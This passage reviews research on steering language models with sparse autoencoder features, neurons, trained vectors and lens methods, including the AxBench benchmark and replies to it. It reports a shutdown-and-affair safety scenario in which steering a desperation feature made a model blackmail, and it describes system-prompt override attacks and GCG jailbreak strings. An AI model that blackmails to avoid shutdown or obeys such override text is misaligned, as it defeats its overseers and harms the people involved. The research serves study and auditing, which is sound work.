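Output language is an easier target because a feature's activating text and its intended effect are both unambiguous. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for features specific to German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. They ran 1,000 sentences in each of these languages and in English through three models, and scored every feature by its activity in one language minus its average activity in the other five. The score also set the steering strength, so they did not have to search for one, though they tried several features per layer and reported the best.

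In the first test, the model had to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language", and the feature determined which language that was. The output was in the intended language 92% of the time on average, compared with about 97% when the prompt named the language. Steering individual neurons instead of features did much worse.

BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference, differed far more, averaging about 12 with steering and 32 with prompting. The feature controlled the language as predicted, and the steered translations were mostly correct. But it also interfered with stopping, so the models often added new English sentences or long strings of digits after finishing a translation.

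In the second test, Llama 3.1 8B received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, all answers | Correct, among those in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
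| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steering worked better than the prompt in Spanish and Chinese, and combining the two worked best in all three languages. The last column suggests that steering did not greatly damage the model's ability to answer, although some of those percentages are based on only 20 to 40 answers. Zwirner and colleagues think the combination works because the feature strengthens a response that the prompt has already started.

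This test may have been unusually unfavorable to prompting. Zwirner and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which isn't trained to follow instructions, and put the request for another language in brackets after an English question. The Eiffel Tower experiment used the instruction-trained version of the same model, where a plain request in the system prompt worked much better than steering with the feature.

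## AxBench: interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The experiments on coffee, refusal and language features each covered a few targets. In January 2025, *AxBench* compared features, steering vectors, fine-tuning and prompts on hundreds of concepts. Sparse autoencoder features steered much worse than prompts or fine-tuning, and several later papers try to overturn or explain that result.

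### What the benchmark measures

The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answer. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Every concept is the machine-written label of a feature in a public sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder therefore has a feature for every concept, but *AxBench* notes that some of the labels may be wrong.

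Methods that learn from examples use 144 synthetic texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model turns the concept into a short steering prompt, which goes before the instruction.

An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2: c for how well it includes the concept, i for how well it follows the instruction, and f for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment:

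3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of each case. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. This answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer also scored 2 for the concept, but 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

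For methods with an adjustable strength, AxBench generates answers to ten new instructions at each of several strengths. It uses five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to compute the score.

### Prompting first, features far behind

| Method | What it changes | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained transformation | 0.741 |
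| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, through one direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, through one direction | 0.165 |

Directions from linear probes and two other methods scored lower still, between about 0.10 and 0.13. If every answer scored either 0 or 1.5, the features' average of 0.165 would mean that about one answer in nine succeeded. Prompting was also far from perfect, scoring about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model.

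*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The detection score of an activation h is max(0, h·w). During training, the method adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. It adjusts w so that the steered model predicts answers containing the concept, and uses a penalty to keep detection scores low on tokens outside the top k. Difference-in-means steering also adds a single vector at one layer, but it doesn't adjust that vector according to its effect on the output.

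AxBench also tests how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept, and the ranking is different. Difference in means was among the best detectors, although it steered less than half as well as ReFT-r1. For the autoencoders, AxBench also tried ignoring the feature labels and picking the feature that best separated examples with the concept from those without. This improved detection but not steering. On the 9B model, the steering score went from 0.191 to 0.186 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.143 at layer 31.

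### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely. One of their input features responds to the word "primary", but steering with it made the model repeat "school".

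They give every feature a score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the model's output step ranks highest when applied to the feature's direction alone. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score takes an experiment:

1. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature's activity by ten times the highest activity of any feature on that text.
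3. Of the 20 tokens, find the one that now ranks highest as the next word, and note its rank r and probability p.
4. Compute (1 − r/V) × p, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and subtract the same quantity without steering.

After a neutral opening, the quantity without steering is close to zero, so one run of the model is enough. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the rank barely affects the result unless the token is ranked thousands of places down. In practice, the output score is close to the probability of the token the feature promotes most. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

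Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the output. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few features in any layer had both high input scores and high output scores.

They then repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a minimum output score:

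| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Features, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, as first reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as first reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as first reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores first reported. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered features, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter tests only whether a feature promotes the tokens that its direction points to, without using the label. Passing the filter therefore indicates that a feature will have a fairly predictable effect, but not that its label is right.

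### Labels from people's own tags

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels as well as the choice of features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated the feature as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold. They then looked for the feature-tag pairs that agreed best.

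The measure of agreement is a version of the F1 score:

2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP counts posts where both the feature and the tag are present, FP counts posts with only the feature, and FN counts posts with only the tag. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1. The researchers adjusted w to how common the tag is, so for a tag on 5% of posts, w is about 53. A feature that is active on many untagged posts therefore scores very badly, even if it is also active on every tagged one. The researchers dropped rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the best 50 of the remaining pairs.

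Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32 gave scores close to LoRA's original score of about 0.6 for several forums. Prompting with the same labels still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the features did bring up the topics that people's tags had named. The steered outputs were weaker mainly in fluency and in following the instruction.

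Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their selected features with the old machine-written labels. Steering still worked better than with random features, so some of the improvement must come from choosing better features rather than from better labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given the earlier result. Features that are active on a topic and hardly anywhere else may usually promote that topic too.

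The method did not work on Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with public autoencoders. They also found faults in the judge. Steering with a "cavalry" feature changed "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse, and the judge scored the result 0 for the concept. Such errors lower the scores of features with slightly inexact labels.

### Whether the replies compare like with like

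| | Features in *AxBench* | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Language model | Language model | Users' tags |
| Test of the effect before selection | None | Output score | Output score |
| Instructions used to tune each feature's strength | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Concepts scored | All 500 per site | Those that passed the filter | Best 50 matches per forum |

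AxBench chose the steering strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features, and present their own separate tuning as a difference. Their method actually differs in choosing each strength from 15 instructions instead of five, which makes a bad choice less likely.

A more serious problem is that both replies changed the list of concepts without rescoring all the rival methods. Filtering removes concepts whose features do little, and some of those concepts may be vague or hard to write about for any method. A fair comparison would need new scores for prompting and LoRA on the remaining concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting with their new labels, and its score also rose, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than many machine-written descriptions. LoRA would probably have improved too, but they compared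 their features with LoRA's old score.

Arad and colleagues also calculated the score in a different order. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer, then averages the results. They averaged each score over a concept's five test answers first, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Each answer's harmonic mean is 0, so the benchmark's average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower result, and it raises the score most when a method often fails on one criterion at a time, as strong steering does. This could be one reason their unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, where the benchmark had found 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest two other reasons, the different sample of instructions and the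 instability of AI judges. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The original LoRA score was also a low baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) retrained LoRA on 500 of the benchmark's concepts in Gemma 2 2B, choosing learning rates for the best judged score, and reached 0.914, compared with about 0.64 originally for that model. A feature that matches the original LoRA score is probably still well short of what fine-tuning can do.

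Labelled features still have some use for steering. Filtering improved the scores within a single study, with the same judge and averaging method, and human tags identified features that brought up the right topic. Features are clearly better than the score of 0.165 suggests, but the replies do not establish how much better they are on the original test.

### A better direction in the same place

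A single vector can steer much better than the features did. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the answer without it more likely when its direction is removed. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, such a vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.322 for a difference in means. Both steer through the same kind of addition, so much of the weakness of the older vectors must come from their directions.

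On the 2B model, the trained vector scored 0.756 at layer 10, compared with 0.698 for prompting. Prompting improved more with model size. On Gemma 3 27B, tested with fewer concepts and longer answers, prompting scored 1.547 and the vector scored 1.269.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the need to search for a steering strength, which can take hundreds of sampled answers per vector. They trained the strength together with the direction and added the resulting vector only at tokens in the prompt. On AxBench, this did better than adding vectors throughout the answer.

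Methods fitted more directly to the effect that the judge scores tend to rank higher. A feature's label comes from reading text, so steering with the feature tests whether the label predicts its effect. A trained vector produces the concept because training rewarded it for doing so, and its success is little evidence of how the model represented the concept beforehand. Hsu and colleagues steered successfully with random directions once they had trained the strengths, which is a reason not to infer more from a trained vector's success.

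### Is prompting the right rival?

Prompting is usually better than steering for simply getting a model to mention a concept such as baseball. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on AxBench's concepts in both Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation steering method beat prompting at expressing the concept without also causing more side effects overall. Methods with trained interventions tended to offer better trade-offs than those without.

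Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research, where researchers can use it to check whether a feature causes what its label describes.

If the aim is a control parameter with a known meaning, prompting is useful mainly as an estimate of how well the model can do. When a 2B model can't write sensibly about a concept even when asked, a low steering score is little evidence about the feature. But testing whether the feature's label is right requires comparing it with other directions, such as features with different labels. Yang and colleagues include a useful control of this kind, a difference in means computed with the same data and procedure after shuffling which examples are marked as containing the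 concept, so that the direction no longer represents it.

Prompts also lack two practical properties of a parameter. Yang and colleagues note that they have no built-in way to adjust the strength continuously. And because a prompt is text, other text can override it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what a model must not do in its answers, and had users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. They scored answers as before, but with the concept score reversed so that avoiding the forbidden behaviour earned points:

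| Model | System prompt before the user's message | System prompt after it | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The larger model's instructions were easier to override, probably because it also follows the user's instructions better. Against a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, a system prompt placed after the user's message did about as well as the vector in Gemma 3 12B. Without an attack, prompting suppressed the benchmark's ordinary concepts better than the vector did (1.258 against 1.031 in the 27B model). The case for a vector is therefore strongest when the person writing the input may not want the behaviour the developer chose.

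### Steering the way a model reasons

Prompting also works less well once a model is thousands of tokens into its reasoning. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to switch two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, partway through a problem, to one of five strategies: rereading the problem, planning, backtracking, checking a result another way, or trying out an assumption.

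They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the last layer of each model, then selected features by their effect in two stages. First, they applied the output step to each feature's direction and kept features with at least two of a strategy's typical words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. This left 143 features in one model and 357 in the other. Next, they steered with each remaining feature on 50 partial solutions to competition problems, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered continuation. They set each feature's steering strength by lowering it from a high value until the text stopped repeating itself.

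On new problems, three AI judges voted on the same question. These are the average success rates over both models and all five strategies:

| Method | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the strategy's typical words | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Steering vector from contrasting examples | 0.62 | 0.72 |
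| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Here the features beat both the steering vectors and the instructions, the reverse of the original benchmark's result. The test is easier in one respect, because the judges assessed only whether the strategy was more visible, not the quality of the reasoning. The features had also been selected by a search that used the same kind of judgement, whereas people wrote the inserted instructions by hand. The baselines did not include a random direction.

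The experiment does support choosing features by their output. Of the features that passed the first stage, 61% in one model and 52% in the other could control a strategy. When Fang and colleagues instead chose the same number of features by their activity on the strategy's typical words, only 33% and 27% could.

They argue that the features represent strategies and don't just promote keywords, because directly raising the keywords' scores worked much less well. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features may act on the output of the last layer, which is followed only by a rescaling and the output step. Steering would then raise and lower the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary in a nearly fixed pattern, so it may be a richer version of the keyword method. Features from somewhat earlier layers of Qwen3-8B also worked, and there the model still has some layers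 left to process the change.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether changing strategy could correct wrong answers. They collected problems the models had got wrong, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning so that it continued, and steered towards a strategy chosen by a separate trained model. In the Llama-based model, this corrected 33% of errors on MATH-500, compared with 21% when the model continued reasoning without steering. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 24% and 18%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The average gain over both models and three sets of problems was seven percentage points, counting only answers that were initially wrong.

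## Choosing features and neurons by what they do downstream

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described an experiment on a language model that answered "Green" when asked "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one active feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting another had no effect, even though the two had seemed equally likely to be responsible. Both were active on the same word of the prompt, in similar middle layers. Elsewhere, both had been most active on coding text about the colour green, and the words each directly promoted were all related to green.

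Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call the feature with no effect A and the other B. Their work, which they describe as preliminary, addresses a gap in the tests used so far. Neither a feature's label nor its output score shows what the feature will do on a particular prompt.

### Following a feature's connections

The two green features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a large dictionary of features, but it uses them to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

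Features built this way have connections that researchers can calculate from the weights. If feature i adds the vector dᵢ to the residual stream, and a later feature j uses the vector eⱼ to measure the stream, each unit of i's activation directly changes the input to j by dᵢ·eⱼ. This product is called a virtual weight. Many large virtual weights rarely matter because the features they connect are rarely active on the same text.

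TWERA, the measure that Goel and colleagues use, multiplies each virtual weight by statistics on how the two features are active together. Suppose a green feature has a virtual weight of 3 to a golf course feature that is almost never active at the same time, and a weight of 1 to a web design feature that often is. TWERA ranks the web design feature above the golf course feature, even though its virtual weight is smaller.

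Feature A connected most strongly to features for hex codes, the six-digit codes that programmers use for colours. Feature B connected most strongly to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This explains why only B affected the answer to the question about grass. It also implies that A should matter when the answer is a hex code. To test this, the researchers asked "What is the hex value of green?" and inhibited A. The answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

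### Ranking features that look alike

To test whether this works more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its activity by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", only a feature for the colour blue changed the answer. The same group included a feature for red, green and blue as a set of colour channels, and a feature that was probably about colours in general.

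Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have the effect. The score is the normalised rank of the right feature, (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1). A score of 0 means the right feature ranked first, and random ranking averages 0.5 for any group size.

| What Opus saw for each feature | Normalised rank | Average place in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.457 | 2.8 |
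| Activating text and promoted words | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Activating text and connections | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |
| (Random ranking) | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The connections helped more than the promoted words, and both conditions that included connections did better than both that didn't. The gain looks real but small. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, since ranking each one at random would typically give a score about 0.12 above or below 0.5. The comparison between kinds of information is more reliable than the comparison with chance because every condition used the same groups. The score of 0.457 doesn't show how well labels work in general, because the researchers had picked features whose descriptions look alike.

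They also tried the method on a safety test, a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others led to features about discussing it. Adding that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, while adding any of the others had no effect.

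Goel and colleagues tested a handful of features in one scenario and give no rates. But an auditor who picked a "desperation" feature by its label could easily have steered with the wrong one, seen no change, and concluded that desperation plays no part in the behaviour.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders to test whether those with easier-to-describe features steer better. They used three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

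Each autoencoder received an interpretability score and a steering score. The interpretability score measured how well a language model could predict which new passages would activate a feature, using a description it had written from examples. The steering score was the AxBench score, measured on 100 features from each autoencoder. The rankings by these two scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that, of two autoencoders picked at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time.

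Some link was to be expected, because AxBench scores a feature on whether it produces the concept in its label, so a wrong label also lowers the steering score. The link was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders (0.54 with about 50 active features) and seemed to disappear in the densest, but most of these figures are uncertain because there were only 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features with good labels hardly affect the output, so they looked for a quick way to find the ones that do. They turn up one feature, run the model once, and compute how the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens have changed, using

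C = −(1/k) Σ log p

With k = 2, two tokens at 50% each give C = 0.69, while tokens at 98% and 1% give 2.31. The paper describes lower values as more confident, but for k above 1 the formula usually gives higher values when the model is more confident. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens the feature promotes.

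Features chosen by this measure steered 52.5% better on average than features chosen by the output score. The comparison may overstate the new measure's advantage, because the researchers sorted features into tiers by the size of the change, tested the tiers, and kept the best tier for each autoencoder.

After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. That conclusion may be too strong, because their outline of the method says the last comparison was between interpretability and the *gain* in steering score. If so, a link of zero would mean only that selection helps well-labelled and badly labelled autoencoders equally, and labels could still matter for the final score.

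### Steering with groups of related features

A large autoencoder often splits one concept across several features. In a single layer of Llama, for example, five features represent coffee. Many methods therefore build a steering vector from dozens or hundreds of features. They typically rank features by how differently each one activates on examples with and without the target behaviour, then keep the top k.

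*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) shows that the top k features are not the best set for steering. Steering usually improved quickly as k grew, then levelled off or got worse. Some sets made up of the top 50 features and another 50 drawn at random from the next 100 did better than the top 100.

One method fills part of the set of steered features with neighbours of the high-ranking ones. For each high-ranking feature, it adds the features whose directions are most similar to it by cosine similarity, even if they ranked lower. It multiplies each neighbour's strength by its similarity, so a neighbour with an original strength of 5 and a similarity of 0.6 gets a strength of 3. The method was tested with two models, four ranking methods and three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and handling conflicts between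 a text and what the model has learned. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average), with almost no change in fluency.

This result is compatible with the green features, which looked alike but acted differently, because the two studies measure different kinds of similarity. The green features had similar activating text and promoted similar words, while Liu and colleagues compare the directions that features add to the model. Two features that add nearly the same direction must have nearly the same effect when steered at the same strength, whatever text activates them.

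Part of the improvement could come from stronger steering. Two directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 1.90 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, so a set with more neighbours tends to produce a longer vector. A fair test would compare vectors of equal length.

In AxBench, single features did worse than ordinary steering vectors computed as a difference in means. Here, vectors that combine many features beat them on all three tasks in Llama 2 7B and on two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

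### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

All these methods depend on a dictionary that someone has to train. A language model already contains a smaller set of units with a similar structure. Each feed-forward part adds Σ aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, as in Astra's edit of Qwen. Each number aⱼ is the activation of one neuron, and wⱼ, its column in the output matrix, is fixed after training. A neuron is therefore a steering vector whose strength the model sets according to context. Holding neuron j at a value c adds

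(c − aⱼ)wⱼ

to the residual stream, which has the same form as clamping a feature but involves no second network and no reconstruction error.

Researchers largely gave up on individual neurons because many of them are active on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reconsiders that objection by looking at what neurons add. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, though the two topics otherwise have little in common. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

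In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Whether a neuron activates on unrelated kinds of text matters less for steering, because steering uses only wⱼ.

In Llama and Qwen, aⱼ can be positive or negative because it is the product of a gate, which is close to zero unless its input is positive, and a second number that can have either sign. A neuron can therefore push along wⱼ or against it, and researchers call these directions its two poles. The John neuron produces "John" by adding −wⱼ, so increasing aⱼ would have the opposite effect.

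### Translating a direction into words with the J-lens

To choose a neuron by its output, researchers need to know what its column means. Applying the model's output step directly to the column often gives nonsense in early and middle layers, because later layers change how the model represents a concept. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this.

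A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes when one number in an earlier activation rises slightly. The slopes depend on the text, so the researchers average them over a thousand prompts and, within each prompt, over every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. For layer ℓ this gives

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

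For Llama 3.1 8B, J_ℓ would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million per layer. The lens multiplies an activation h by J_ℓ and applies the usual rescaling and output step, as if J_ℓ replaced all the remaining layers.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the output step gave "green" a score equal to the first and "red" a score equal to the second. If later layers on average swap the two numbers, then

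J = [0 1; 1 0]

Applying the output step directly to a middle-layer activation of (0, 1) gives "red". The J-lens first maps the activation to (1, 0), which correctly gives "green".

Slopes from a single prompt would partly reflect what the model was doing on that prompt. Averaging them over many prompts mostly keeps what an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The results are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Each direction in the lens also corresponds to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to express is harder to find. And since slopes describe the effects of small changes, the lens may be a poor guide to very strong steering.

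Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions in the text with unreliable slopes. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

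### Picking neurons without training

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons from open models as control parameters. They chose the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple search for similar text, based on the passages that most activated each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and the words that the J-lens gave for its output vector. Neither method used labelled examples or further training.

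The selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The result is surprising because Zwirner and colleagues found neurons much worse than autoencoder features for switching a model's language. Success may therefore depend on how researchers select the neurons, or on the behaviour being steered. Having many candidates probably helps. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each with two possible signs, so a search that includes their outputs has a good chance of finding one close to a common concept. There may be no such neuron for a rare or complicated behaviour, whereas a difference in means can combine many directions into one.

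### Whether neurons can replace learned features

The steering result came during a larger dispute about superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. If that is right, sparse autoencoders solve a problem that hardly exists. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most lenient measure.

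Cammarata thinks many of the apparent mixtures arise because a neuron gradually comes to respond to more things. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" began responding to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata accepts that the 90% depends on how much one counts weak activations and on what one considers a single job.

A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives more exact results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward parts called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted whether a neuron would be active on a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy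 to tell apart.

In another test, more relevant to steering, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. An accurate description of when a neuron is active can thus often stand in for the neuron itself.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models and got a less encouraging picture. With the same 2.9% limit on the loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original figure also left out an expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included it, the Qwen model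 kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

These results concern how many neurons matter and don't test the claim that 90% of them have one main job. They mainly weaken the case for using neurons to explain everything a model does on a given token, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions. A control parameter needs only one neuron whose output has a known and sufficiently specific effect, however tangled the rest of the network is. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for commercial models whose designs are secret.

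### From words to a direction and back

The J-lens can also be used for steering. If we ignore the rescaling step, a small push δ at layer ℓ changes a token's score by r·δ on average, where r is the token's row in the product of the output matrix and J_ℓ. For a push of a given length, the change is largest when δ points along r. Each row is therefore a steering vector for one token, built without example texts.

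Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried this idea on a laptop with Qwen3-1.7B, deriving vectors from a few words related to each behaviour. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals. For complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, they were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate, as one would expect from a lens limited to single tokens.

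A method from November 2026 starts from a finished steering vector and looks for text with the same effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls it ActGCG, after GCG, a search technique known mainly for finding strings that get around a model's safety training. It works in three steps:

1. Run a prompt with the steering vector added at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, and record the activations there in four layers. These are the target, t.
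2. Add a string of tokens to the end of the prompt, run the model without steering, and record the activations a at the same places.
3. Keep replacing tokens in the string to reduce the total squared difference, Σ |a − t|².

A string whose activations closely match the target reproduces the vector's effect without any change to activations during generation. The method accepts any direction, including one with no label, but it may not find a match for every one. A strong vector can push activations to values that no text produces, and the difference will then stay large however long the search runs. Because the search compares only activations, the string it finds may be no easier to interpret than the vector.

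## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Before building a vector for a behaviour, someone usually has to write good examples of it. In August 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme automated that work for character traits such as sycophancy and called the resulting vectors persona vectors. A related project in January 2026 looked for a single direction that separates a model's ordinary assistant character from the other characters it can play.

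### From a written description to a vector

The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) needs only the name of a trait and a description of what it means. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, reused it for 240 traits, in these steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a scoring guide. For "impolite", one instruction asks for harsh answers and its partner for respectful ones. The questions invite the trait without naming it.
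2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, so that the researchers can drop material on which the instructions had no clear effect.
4. The researchers take the difference in means between the answers with the trait and those without it, using the activations at all tokens of each answer.

Each trait has one persona vector per layer. Adding a vector should bring out the trait it is labeled with. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts, the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced invented facts.

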